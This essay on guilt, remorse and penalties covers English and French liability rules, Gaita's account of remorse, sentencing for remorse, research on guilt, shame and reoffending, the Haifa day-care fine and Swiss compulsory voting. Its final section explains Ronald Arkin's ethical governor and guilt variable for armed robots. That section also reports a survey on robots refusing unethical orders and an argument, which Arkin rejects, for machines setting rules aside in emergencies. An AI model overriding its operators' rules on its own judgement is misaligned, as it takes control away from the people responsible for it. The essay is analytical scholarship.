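English law does not apply strict liability to ordinary road accidents, so the lorry driver would probably owe the parents nothing. *Motorist cleared of blame for four year old boys injuries*, by the law firm Fieldings Porter, reports a High Court case in which a Land Rover crushed a boy as he was crossing the road. His lawyers claimed that the driver had negligently failed to keep a proper lookout. The court cleared her, and the firm comments that judges have to put sentiment aside, although most people would like a badly injured child to receive damages.

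France has a stricter rule. Under a 1985 law, a driver involved in an accident must generally compensate an injured pedestrian even if the driver was not at fault, and in practice the insurer pays.

Neither rule matches what the driver feels, and strict liability works just as well when nobody feels anything. In England he may long to give the parents something although he owes them nothing. In France a company pays the parents, and he may feel that he himself has still done nothing for them.

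Wojtowicz still finds a useful model in the law of civil injuries, because its remedies aim to repair the harm, even though claims usually depend on a wrong. If one man breaks another's fishing rod, he can mend it, or take the owner hiking if he only wanted an excuse to be outdoors. Nothing comparable would help the parents of a dead child. For them and the driver, Wojtowicz suggests adapting the meetings that some justice systems arrange between offenders and victims. The two sides would meet to understand what happened and what it has meant in their lives, without anybody repenting.

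### Gaita on remorse and the victim

The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita gives the victim a still more central place. In *Good and Evil: An Absolute Conception* (1991), he describes remorse as a pained recognition of the meaning of what one has done, and so of one's victim as a particular, irreplaceable human being. A murderer may have known all along that killing is wrong and that his victim had a name and a family, but in remorse he comes to understand what those facts mean.

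Gaita used parody to show how badly some moral theories fit this experience. A killer who suddenly grasps what he has done might well cry out, "My God, what have I done?" It would be absurd for him to add, "I have violated the social contract!", because even if he has, he is thinking about the person he killed.

Gaita's account treats remorse as more than the internal sanction that Mill described. If a pill could take away the pain of remorse, the killer would lose a deterrent and, on Gaita's account, part of his understanding of what he had done. Robert Sparrow later used this account to argue that machines cannot be moral.

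One of Gaita's examples resembles the lorry driver's case. During the Second World War, a Dutch woman sheltered Jews who were fleeing the Nazis, then asked them to leave because their presence endangered her work in the resistance. The Nazis caught and killed them. Years later she said that Hitler had made her a murderess. Hardly anyone would blame her, and Gaita does not. But he does not think she was simply confused, because she was facing what her decision had meant for those people. Unlike the lorry driver, she had made a choice that put them in danger, so she had more to question in her own conduct.

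Gaita claims too much if he means that remorse is the only way to see what a victim is. The child's parents have nothing to be remorseful about, yet they know better than the driver who the child was. People can also feel remorse towards the wrong person, as Huck does when he thinks of Miss Watson. Gaita could answer that Huck's pangs are not genuine remorse, since people who feel genuine remorse see others as they are. But then Huck would need to know who had been wronged before he could tell whether his remorse was genuine.

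### Remorse in court

Kant argued that no court can make people care about a purpose, but courts reward offenders who seem to care about what they have done. The Sentencing Council (2019), which writes sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, says courts may reduce a sentence if satisfied that the offender is genuinely remorseful. This reduction is separate from the one for a guilty plea, which an offender might enter only because the evidence is overwhelming. The Council adds that merely claiming to be sorry may not be enough, and that courts should never treat a lack of remorse as an aggravating factor.

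That last rule protects an unrepentant offender less than it seems to. Suppose a judge would normally give 12 months for an offence and takes off two for remorse. The unrepentant offender then gets two months more than the repentant one, although the judge has added nothing to his sentence. The rule does at least protect a defendant who still insists he is innocent from getting more than the normal 12 months.

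The original wording of the guidance, in the Sentencing Council's *M3 Remorse* (2019), warned courts that an offender's demeanour "could be misleading" because of, among other things, nervousness, immaturity or pressure from other people in the room. A revision in April 2024 added mental disorder, learning disabilities and communication difficulties, including those of people whose first language is not English. It also points courts to the pre-sentence report, if there is one.

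The Council has sounded more confident about judges elsewhere. *How can an admission or apology assist?*, a page for defendants by the law firm Burton Copeland, quotes the Council's statement that sentencers are "adept at assessing" remorse. The Council based this partly on interviews in which judges described how they assess it. Such interviews can show that judges think carefully about remorse, but not that they assess it correctly. A judge seldom finds out whether an offender who seemed sorry was in fact sorry.

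Research gives little support for this confidence. Rocksheng Zhong and colleagues (2014) interviewed 23 American judges and found that they disagreed widely about what indicates remorse. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues (2012) filmed people describing real misdeeds with either genuine or faked remorse. They coded the films frame by frame and found that the fakers showed a wider range of emotions and changed more abruptly from one to another. So there may be visible signs, but a judge in court cannot study a stranger's face frame by frame. The American legal scholar Susan Bandes (2016) reviewed the subject and concluded that there was no evidence that anyone could evaluate remorse accurately in a courtroom.

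Jurors face the same difficulty, sometimes with a life at stake. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (1998) interviewed jurors from death penalty cases in South Carolina. Those who believed that the defendant was sorry tended to vote for life imprisonment, though they may have been wrong about his remorse.

Rewarding remorse also makes it harder to detect, because it gives unrepentant offenders a reason to act sorry. Deeds are better evidence than words when they require a sacrifice, as when a thief repays his victim before the police find him. But a rich thief can do this more easily than a poor one. In *Remorse*, Grehan, who worked as a probation officer for 20 years, asks what it means to feel remorse and whether it should affect sentences at all.

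### Guilt, shame and reoffending

A court might take remorse into account because a remorseful offender is less likely to offend again. The best-known evidence comes from *Two Faces of Shame* (Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez, 2014), a study of 476 inmates of a county jail outside Washington, D.C. Soon after the inmates arrived, the psychologists measured how prone each was to guilt and to shame, and how readily each blamed other people or circumstances. They interviewed 332 of the inmates a year after release and obtained official arrest records for 446. According to George Mason University's *Can the Circle Be Broken?*, police had arrested 40% of those interviewed within a year of release, and two-thirds had either been in trouble with the police or committed a crime that nobody detected.

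Pacific Standard's *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend?* quotes researchers who distinguish shame, which focuses on the self ("I am a bad person"), from guilt, which focuses on an act ("I did a bad thing"). This differs from Benedict's contrast, because a person can think either thought with or without an audience.

Inmates more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year. Proneness to shame made no overall difference, but the researchers found two opposite effects behind this. Inmates who felt more shame were also more likely to blame others, and those who blamed others reoffended more. But among inmates equally inclined to blame others, those more prone to shame reoffended less. The questions about wanting to hide accounted for most of this pattern. The researchers suggest that ashamed people may keep away from everyone after release, including friends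 who would lead them back into crime.

The guilt result is more reliable than the explanation of shame. Researchers can't assign inmates to feel ashamed, so the separate effects depend on a statistical model, and other differences between the inmates could have produced them. Tangney, Stuewig and colleagues (2011) had tested the questionnaire on 550 inmates facing serious charges in *Assessing Jail Inmates’ Proneness to Shame and Guilt*. It measures a general tendency by asking how people would react in imagined situations. A judge looks for remorse for the actual crime, which an inmate with a high score may not feel.

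Findings from other studies are more consistent for guilt than for shame. Among 1,243 young men in six German prisons, those who felt guiltier at the start of their sentence reoffended less, while those who felt more ashamed reoffended more. Spruit and colleagues (2016), in *The relation between self-conscious emotions and delinquency*, combined 25 studies and found that both feelings were associated with less delinquency, guilt more strongly (r = −0.278) than shame (r = −0.130). These correlations are modest, as guilt would account for about 8% of the variation in delinquency and shame for less than 2%.

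Correlations like these do not show which came first, since a boy who steals every week may stop feeling bad about it. Walters (2022), in *Conscience and delinquency*, therefore analysed only studies that had measured young people's empathy, guilt or moral reasoning months or years before their delinquency. Conscience, measured in one or more of these ways, still predicted delinquency.

Some of the link may come from how researchers count offences. *Moral development and recidivism* (Van Vugt et al., 2011) combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders. Moral development was related much more strongly to self-reported reoffending (r = 0.32) than to reoffending in official records (r = 0.09). Offenders who want to look good may both claim finer feelings and admit to fewer crimes, though official records miss every undetected crime. The link with reoffending was also weaker for moral emotions (r =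 0.11) than for moral thinking (r = 0.20), which would be surprising if feelings were the main reason people keep to moral norms.

*Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* criticises the research tradition behind these questionnaires for treating guilt as productive and shame as harmful. Tangney and Stuewig themselves wrote that only psychopaths have no capacity for shame, and concluded that for offenders some shame is better than none. The article questions why this should be true only of offenders.

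The most direct test would be to change how offenders feel and see whether they reoffend less. Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior*, looked for controlled studies that had tried this with young offenders. They found none that targeted guilt or shame, but they found 11 studies of programmes meant to improve moral judgement, such as group discussions of dilemmas, and 11 that measured reoffending. The young people's moral judgement improved by about four-tenths of a standard deviation, but the programmes had no detectable effect on how many of them offended again.

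## The Haifa day-care fine: when a penalty replaces guilt

A fine, whether imposed by a court or a day care, adds an external sanction to whatever guilt the offender already feels, but the two together do not always deter people better than guilt alone. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reported that parents who faced a new fine for collecting their children late from day care were late about twice as often as before.

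### The experiment

From January to June 1998, the economists studied ten private day-care centres in one part of Haifa, Israel. The centres looked after children aged one to four and closed at 4 p.m. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they came late. When they did, a teacher waited with the child, and parents rarely came after 4:30.

For the first four weeks the centres only counted late collections. At the start of the fifth week, six centres, picked at random, announced on their notice boards a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for every collection after ten past four. The other four were the control group. Parents paid the fine to the owner with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and the teacher who had waited got none of it. The fine was small but not trivial, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of the seventeenth week the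 centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the counting went on for four more weeks.

The table shows the average number of late collections per centre per week.

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres over the first three or four weeks of the fine, then levelled off, and did not fall when the fine ended. But most parents were punctual throughout. Each centre had about 34 children, so late collections rose from roughly one in twenty to one in nine.

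### Why a fine might make parents later

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and said they could not tell from their data which was right. One does not involve guilt. They described a game in which parents face either a severe manager, who can expel a child if the parents are late too often, or a mild one, who can only charge a fine. Before the fine, parents did not know which kind they had, so they were careful. A manager who introduces a small fine reveals that she is mild, and parents who value the extra time at more than 10 shekels then come later. Cancelling the fine does not make her seem more severe, so they keep coming late.

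The other explanation is about social norms. Before the fine, a parent might think that the teacher who waited was being kind and that he should not take advantage of her. People use unpaid help sparingly, but they buy as much of a paid service as suits them. Once waiting had a price, parents could treat it as another of the centre's services and buy it without guilt or shame. Leslie Green's remark that no one could tell a penalty from a tax under a regime of mere prices applies here on a small scale.

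The change of norms explains why lateness rose better than it explains why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since parents might have gone back to their old restraint. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admitted that using three norms to explain three facts was not ideal. They also suggested that lateness may sustain itself. A teacher already waiting for one child loses very little by waiting for another, so parents impose less on her when they know others will be late.

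### A numerical example

In an invented example, a father could use an extra half hour at work on each of 20 working days a month. The half hour is worth 2 shekels to him on the quietest day, 4 on the next, and so on up to 40 on the busiest. Keeping the teacher waiting makes him feel guilty, which he dislikes as much as losing 30 shekels. He is therefore late only on the five days when the half hour is worth more than 30 shekels to him.

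Then the centre introduces a fine of 10 shekels. If he felt as guilty as before, the guilt and the fine together would be as bad for him as losing 40 shekels, and he would never be late. But suppose paying the fine makes him feel he has settled most of what he owes, and his guilt falls to the equivalent of 10 shekels. The total is now only 20, so he is late on ten days.

Let *B* be the benefit of being late, *G* the guilt without a fine, *F* the fine and *g* the guilt that remains with one. The father is late when *B* > *G* without the fine, and when *B* > *F* + *g* with it. The fine therefore makes him late more often if it is smaller than the guilt it removes, or *F* < *G* − *g*.

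| | Fine | Guilt | Total cost of being late | Days late out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 0 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Small fine, guilt unchanged | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Small fine, guilt reduced | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Medium fine, guilt reduced | 20 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Large fine, guilt reduced | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Fine cancelled, guilt still reduced | 0 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

A fine of 20 shekels exactly makes up for the father's lost guilt, and a fine of 30 stops him being late altogether. Gneezy and Rustichini also thought a large enough fine would work. But the father would then be punctual mainly because of a threat, the typical form of legal pressure, and he would care less about the teacher than before.

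The last row is the worst for the centre, because the father has lost both reasons to be on time. In Haifa, late collections barely changed when the fine ended, averaging 18.5 a week over its last eight weeks and 18.7 afterwards. Perhaps the 10-shekel fine had mattered to very few parents, or perhaps a little guilt returned when it was removed.

A mother who feels no guilt but has the same benefits as the father would be late every day without a fine and on 15 days with a fine of 10 shekels. The fine makes her more punctual and him less so, and its effect on a whole centre depends on how many parents of each kind it has.

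The example simplifies the father's guilt by treating it as one more cost. He feels guilty because he believes he is imposing on the teacher. According to the social norms explanation, the fine changes that belief, so he no longer feels guilty.

### Doubts and further tests

The idea that the fine displaced guilt among the Haifa parents is an inference from counts of late pick-ups, since nobody asked the parents how they felt. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase in lateness, because the researchers assigned the fine at random and lateness rose in every centre that had it. But the study covered only ten centres and one size of fine, and a different notice or amount might have had a different effect.

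The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'*, used the paper as an example of careless standards in the field. He complained that behavioural economists gladly accept "intuitive and 'sexy' results" without enough criticism (quoted by Econlib). Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, then reported a repeat of the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, whose managers had agreed to let Rubinstein telephone them. Lateness rose again under a 10-shekel fine. It rose further after the fine ended (p = 0.0045), as it does in the example.

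This time the researchers recorded each family separately, and the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness most. These families may have worked long hours and valued the extra time more, which could explain the increase even if they had little guilt for the fine to remove. The repeat makes the basic result more credible, though the same two researchers ran it and published it only as a short note.

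In an online survey that asked people to imagine the Haifa case, participants said that a fine would make them late less often, whereas the real parents came late more often. Participants also showed very little sign that a fine would make them care less about the social side of being late. These answers are weak evidence about real parents, because people may not foresee that a fine would change how they see the teacher.

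Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, came closer to testing the explanation itself. They paid participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. One group faced no fine for this, another a low fine, and the third a fine in proportion to the extra work. The fines went to the partner. Overall, the three groups kept the agreement equally often, but fines made selfish participants keep it more often and those who generally cared about other people keep it less often.

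When the money went to the experimenter instead, the fine made the considerate participants more likely to keep the agreement. They could no longer think of it as compensating the partner, so it could only be a penalty. This is good evidence that a payment can displace a moral motive when it looks like an exchange. The experiment does not match Haifa perfectly, because the teachers who waited there received none of the money. To see the fine as an exchange, parents would have had to think of themselves as paying the centre as a whole.

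Payment to the victim does not always weaken people's motives, however. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) compared fines with damages of the same size in experiments on preventing accidents. Participants took less care when facing a fine that went to a good cause than when facing damages, perhaps because the good cause made it easier to pay with a clear conscience.

### A French town where the fine worked

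In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) estimate in *La construction d'une sanction* that late collections fell by about 40%, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

The town had prepared the fine for a year with a working group that included parents and staff. Families paid between €1 and €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on their income. The town usually excused a single delay of up to 15 minutes, and it could exclude the children of parents who were persistently late. Its letter to parents explained that lateness disrupted the family lives of the staff. The mayor told the council about a parent who had been seen shopping at Monoprix and then collected a child an hour late without apologizing.

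The evidence is weaker than in Haifa because there was no control group. Only 11 centres had complete records for 2012, and Deschamps and Pénin extrapolated from these to all 32. In those 11 centres, late collections fell from 271 in the first five months of 2012 to 157 in the same months of 2013, although they rose in three centres.

Both explanations of the Haifa result can account for the difference. A parent in Asnières still had to fear something worse than a fine, and the letter gave them a reason to keep feeling guilty. The fine was also much larger for many families. Deschamps and Pénin acknowledge that they cannot say how much each factor contributed.

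### The Swiss duty to vote

A very small fine can accompany a strong norm. In 1951 five Swiss cantons required citizens to vote and fined those who did not, usually one franc, worth less than a dollar. Four abolished the duty and the fine between 1971 and 1985, while Schaffhausen kept both. Funk (2004) asked in *Is there an expressive function of Law?* whether abolition affected turnout. If only the money mattered, abolition should have made almost no difference.

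Funk compared turnout across the cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, controlling for lasting differences between cantons, nationwide changes, and factors such as age and education. On average, abolishing the legal duty to vote lowered turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points. Postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polls, had no detectable effect on turnout, so few voters had probably been turning out just to save a franc. Funk concluded that the law had supported people's sense that they ought to vote.

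The fine for not voting may have supported shame as well as duty. The yearly bill reminded people that they had failed to vote, and the officials who collected the fines, who at one time went to people's houses, knew who had not voted.

Funk's evidence comes from only four changes in the law, and the results differed greatly between cantons. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau, but there was no clear effect in Zurich. Without Aargau, Funk's estimates of the average fall are between 3 and 7 points, and the lower estimate could be due to chance. Aargau also abolished its duty to vote in 1971, the year Swiss women gained the vote in national elections. Funk's method accounts for that change only if it affected turnout by the same amount in every canton.

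Legislators in the Indian state of Karnataka introduced a duty instead of removing one. ScienceBlog's *Unenforced Voting Laws Can Still Boost Turnout* reports that the state made voting compulsory in local council elections in 2015 and deliberately did not enforce the law. Turnout rose by 6.5 to 14 points.

### When a penalty supports conscience

The size of a fine cannot be all that matters, since the one-franc fine for not voting in Switzerland should have been a weaker deterrent than the 10-shekel fine in Haifa. Parents who paid the Haifa fine also got half an hour of a teacher's time in return, so it was easy to see the fine as a price. Swiss citizens who paid the franc received no service, and voting was still a duty under the law.

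In Zurich, a penalty that supported a norm may have turned into a price. The canton raised its fine for not voting from 1 franc to between 5 and 10, and Funk suggests that people who would have felt guilty under the token fine could now pay the larger one and stay at home with a clear conscience. She calls this speculative because Zurich accounts for most of the variation in the size of the fines. Turnout there was already low when the canton abolished the duty to vote, which could also explain why abolition made so little difference.

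People's reasons for accepting the rule matter too. The notice in Haifa gave the closing time and the amount of the fine but did not mention the teachers, while the letter in Asnières told parents whom they were inconveniencing. A parent who has just read about the staff's own children will find it harder to see the fine as a fee. The experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues supports this, since considerate people responded well to a fine they could not mistake for compensation.

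Legislators also depend on people's existing norms. Turnout fell most in Aargau, where about 80% of citizens had been voting, and Funk argues that a legal duty has more influence where most people already do what it requires. A law that contradicts an entrenched norm may fail, as the Manchu ban on foot-binding did. The model in *Inexpressive Law* implies that such a law can even move people's values further from those it expresses.

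## Arkin's military robot: legal constraints and a guilt variable

Lawmakers cannot fully control how a penalty will affect people's sense of guilt, as the day-care managers in Haifa discovered, but a programmer can build stand-ins for law and guilt and decide exactly how they interact. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did this for armed robots in about 2009. His software included an ethical governor, which checked each proposed attack against the laws of war before the robot could fire, and an ethical adaptor, which tracked a number that Arkin called guilt. This number rose after unexpected harm, and the robot lost the use of its weapons as it increased.

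In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argued that robots might eventually behave better in battle than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain, and it has no anger or fear to cloud its judgement. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About a tenth admitted to hitting or kicking noncombatants or damaging property without need, and the angriest were about twice as likely to have done so. The survey is evidence that conscience and military law often fail under stress, but not that a robot would do better. Arkin conceded that robots could not yet reliably tell fighters from civilians.

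*Communications of the ACM* reported that the Army Research Office gave Arkin $300,000 over three years, far less than his earlier defence grants. In his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), he described the software as an artificial "conscience". He also reported a survey in which 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical, and 49% thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot. The typical respondent was a well-educated young man who liked robots, so the survey is weak evidence of public opinion.

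Arkin's team ran the software only in simulation. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback", and it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use his. He later turned to civilian robots. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hoped to extend the work on guilt to compassion, empathy and remorse in machines that care for children or old people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes his project on how robots could reconcile the conflicting results of different ethical theories.

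### The ethical governor

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes how the ethical governor works. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the robot's weapons. Arkin took the word "governor" from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits.

The governor uses two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's instructions about when its forces may or must use force. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The record for each constraint includes its origin, an explanation in ordinary English, and a logical formula that the software can evaluate. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, has this formula:

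TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The prohibition applies when the robot has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

Once a commander has authorised the mission and accepted responsibility for it, the governor checks each proposed attack in four steps:

1. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks every active prohibition and blocks the attack if even one applies.
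3. It checks the obligations and blocks the attack unless at least one requires it.
4. It searches for a weapon and a way of using it that would destroy the target without causing more collateral damage than the target's military importance allows. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

Let *D* mean that the robot has identified the target, *F*₁ to *F*ₘ that the various prohibitions apply, *O*₁ to *O*ₙ that the various obligations apply, and *P* that a proportionate attack is possible. The robot may then fire only if

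*D* AND NOT (*F*₁ OR … OR *F*ₘ) AND (*O*₁ OR … OR *O*ₙ) AND *P*.

An attack that the law merely permits therefore does not go ahead. Somebody must also have ordered attacks of that kind.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it had authority to attack. Its controller proposed an attack, as the researchers had set it to do for every enemy it identified. The governor blocked the attack because the software classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and it reported the reason to the human commander. The team based this test loosely on the American military's decision in 2006 not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

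In another of the team's simulations, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor ruled out any position for dropping the bomb that would damage the hospital, because that was prohibited. It also ruled out any that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy was not important enough to justify the deaths. It then found a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack. Software that enforces the laws of war will permit some civilian deaths, because those laws allow some that an attacker foresees but does not intend.

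### The ethical adaptor

The adaptor deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Guilty Robots make it into the NYT Magazine's Year in Ideas*, quote an article by Dara Kerr, who wrote that Arkin had considered remorse, compassion and shame before choosing guilt. Guilt suited his purpose because it is a feeling of having done a particular act wrong, which directs attention to what has to change.

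After the robot fires, it estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. The adaptor compares this figure with the estimate the governor made before the attack. If *d* is the actual damage of a given kind, *e* the expected damage and *t* a tolerance that the designers choose, guilt rises whenever *d* − *e* > *t*. With a tolerance of zero for civilian deaths, one more death than expected raises guilt.

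Arkin and colleagues adapted a formula by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, who had used it to model how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. Arkin's team used it to calculate an amount of guilt instead:

increase in guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is how much guilt the situation calls for and *θ* is a threshold set for the individual robot before the mission. The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low military importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same deaths produce half as much guilt on a mission of high importance as on one of low importance.

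To find *β*, the adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and adds the results, along with a term *τ* for criticism from human operators. The researchers chose the weights arbitrarily for the demonstration.

| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Each casualty on the robot's own side | Infinite |
| Each civilian casualty | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows, by size of the misjudgement | 50 |
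| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows, by size of the misjudgement | 25 |

In the team's test, a simulated helicopter carried guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun on a mission of medium importance. It bombed an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians would die and no building would suffer excessive damage. Ground forces then found two dead civilians, and the helicopter's sensors showed a badly damaged building nearby. The software treated each of the two estimates as wrong by one step. With *θ* and *τ* apparently at zero, and nobody hurt on the helicopter's own side, the increase was

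0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75.

The maximum guilt value was 100. The designers group weapons by destructive power and give the most destructive group the lowest threshold. The total of 57.75 was above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disabled them for the rest of the mission. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than the software had estimated. This raised guilt to the maximum, so the adaptor disabled every weapon. A robot in this state can still do reconnaissance.

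Arkin and colleagues do not give the thresholds for the separate weapons or the calculation for the second attack. The following continuation of their example is invented and assumes that the bombs become unavailable above a guilt value of 50, the missiles above 75 and the gun at 100.

| Event | Increase in guilt | Total | Weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission begins | | 0 | Bombs, missiles, gun |
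| A bomb unexpectedly kills two civilians and damages a building | 0.75 × 77 = 57.75 | 57.75 | Missiles, gun |
| A missile attack does no unexpected harm | 0 | 57.75 | Missiles, gun |
| A missile unexpectedly kills one civilian | 0.75 × (1 + 50) = 38.25 | 96 | Gun |
| An operator enters criticism worth 8 points | 0.75 × 8 = 6 | 102 | None |

The successful missile attack in the third row does not reduce the total, because guilt can never fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. Once all the weapons are disabled, they normally stay disabled until people have reviewed what happened. The design also allowed reviewers to respond to a harmful mistake by adding new prohibitions to the governor, but Arkin and colleagues had not yet built this part in the version they describe.

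### Rules a machine cannot break

*Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) calls norms like the governor's "regimented", meaning that their enforcement makes them impossible to break. Its example is a school that wants to stop parents parking outside when they drop off their children. The school could forbid parking and leave the parents to comply, or it could regiment the norm by putting a barrier around the parking place.

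A mother who sees a no-parking sign and drives on has followed a norm, because she could have stopped. If she meets a barrier, she also drives on, but the school can't find out whether she respects the rule without taking the barrier away. The simulated drone would fail that test, because its controller had proposed attacking the funeral and would have done so without the governor. Arkin also recommended designing the robot's behaviour to respect the constraints from the start, which might reduce the number of forbidden proposals. But the robot would still have the governor, because its designers did not want to depend on what it proposed.

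People who accept a norm also take it into account long before they might break it. Mellema and colleagues mention a cyclist who leaves early for a meeting so that she has time to obey the traffic rules. By contrast, Arkin's governor acts only after the controller has proposed an attack, although it can then ask the planning software for an alternative.

The governor leaves the software some options, such as searching for a different weapon or a better position. But the robot cannot decide to break a rule or to be merciful. If an obligation applies, no prohibition does and a proportionate attack is possible, the robot attacks. Human soldiers are less predictable, and may break a rule or show mercy. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, only 15% of whom had fired at enemy positions, though historians have since disputed that figure. Some of the others may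 have held their fire out of pity, which no rule of engagement required.

For people, this lack of choice would matter a great deal. If nobody could break a norm, there would be no reason to appeal to people's respect for it, as Hart described. Physical barriers, like the coercion Kant discussed, can control what people do without making them care about the rule's purpose.

In an armed machine, the same lack of choice is mostly an advantage. A commander doesn't have to worry that the robot will lose its temper or want revenge for a dead comrade. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) rejected an earlier writer's suggestion that machines might set their rules aside in certain emergencies, because it would be unclear who was responsible if a machine did so. They thought that only people should be able to override the laws of war, and that it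 might be wiser to leave out the override altogether.

Their override reverses whatever the governor has decided. One operator can stop an attack immediately. Allowing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The operator must read an explanation of each rule he is about to break and tick it off, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues took the justification from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that a soldier or statesman might have to break the rules when catastrophe is imminent, but must then accept "the burden of guilt that his action entails". Only the people who override the governor can therefore break the robot's rules, and any guilt in Walzer's sense belongs to them.

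The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous robot. Arkin and colleagues answered that designers could make responsibility explicit in advance. Before a mission, their software shows the operator each obligation to use force, and he must accept them one by one and type his name. This establishes who sent the robot, but it does not fully answer Sparrow's objection, because an operator who accepted every obligation may still have had no way to know that the robot would mistake a wedding party for a military convoy.

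Mistakes of this kind are also the main weakness of unbreakable rules. The governor blocks an attack near a hospital only if the software has recognised the hospital. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that to obey even simple ethical rules, a robot would also have to work out which facts are relevant to a decision and infer what the people working with it believe and intend. Arkin's team claimed that without the override for blocked attacks, the system could err only on the side of not firing. Removing the override would stop people from defying the governor, but the robot could still fire wrongly if it misperceived its surroundings.

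### Guilt that comes too late

In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objected that artificial guilt begins to work only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. He reports that Arkin admitted this but replied that the machine could learn to avoid similar situations. LaGrandeur doubted that it would learn enough, because few battlefield situations are alike, and he asked how many atrocities a robot would have to commit before it had enough examples.

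His doubt applies to the review that would have added new prohibitions, because a rule drawn from one disaster may not fit the next. It applies less to the adaptor, which Arkin's team did build. The adaptor disables the bombs everywhere, so it does not have to recognise a similar situation. An unexpected death suggests that the software's damage estimates are unreliable, which is a good reason to stop using the largest weapons wherever the robot goes next.

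The restriction cannot help the first victims, however, and in the team's own test it did not prevent more deaths, because the helicopter switched to missiles and killed more civilians. A designer who took the first error seriously enough could disable every weapon at once. Arkin and colleagues claimed only that a machine able to "throw down one's arms" after unforeseen events was better than one without any such ability. That seems right, provided nobody relies on the adaptor to make up for a poor governor.

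LaGrandeur also complained that Arkin had reduced guilt to a variable that is either true or false, whereas human guilt has degrees. This criticism does not apply to the adaptor described here, because its guilt variable can take any value up to the maximum. A better objection is that a number is not guilt, even if it can vary by degrees.

### A number in place of a feeling

Arkin and colleagues accept part of this objection. They state in a footnote that the robot does not experience guilt as a human might, and that the word refers only to a variable that can change what the robot does. For their purposes, it is enough that the weapon stops working, whether or not any machine could feel remorse.

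Besides the feeling, the variable lacks other parts of guilt. The psychological model that the team adapted treats guilt as a combination of judging oneself responsible, judging that one has broken a norm, thinking worse of oneself, worrying about what one did, and wanting to make amends. The adaptor has rough substitutes for the first two, but nothing that corresponds to making amends, and it represents the dead civilians only as a quantity. Renaming the variable "prediction error" would not change how the program runs.

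The adaptor is closer to the penalty points on a British driving licence. Officials add points for each offence according to a fixed scale, and a driver who collects 12 within three years usually loses her licence for a time, whether or not she is sorry. The adaptor is even stricter, because it adds guilt even when nobody could have foreseen the harm. That resembles strict liability, which Hart thought had almost no place in morals. Arkin meant one component to represent law and the other a moral emotion, but both work more like law.

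The adaptor's treatment of unavoidable harm only superficially resembles the experience of Williams's lorry driver, because the adaptor responds far more to the error in the estimate than to the death. In the team's example, the two dead civilians account for 2 of the 77 points before scaling, and the misjudgements account for the other 75.

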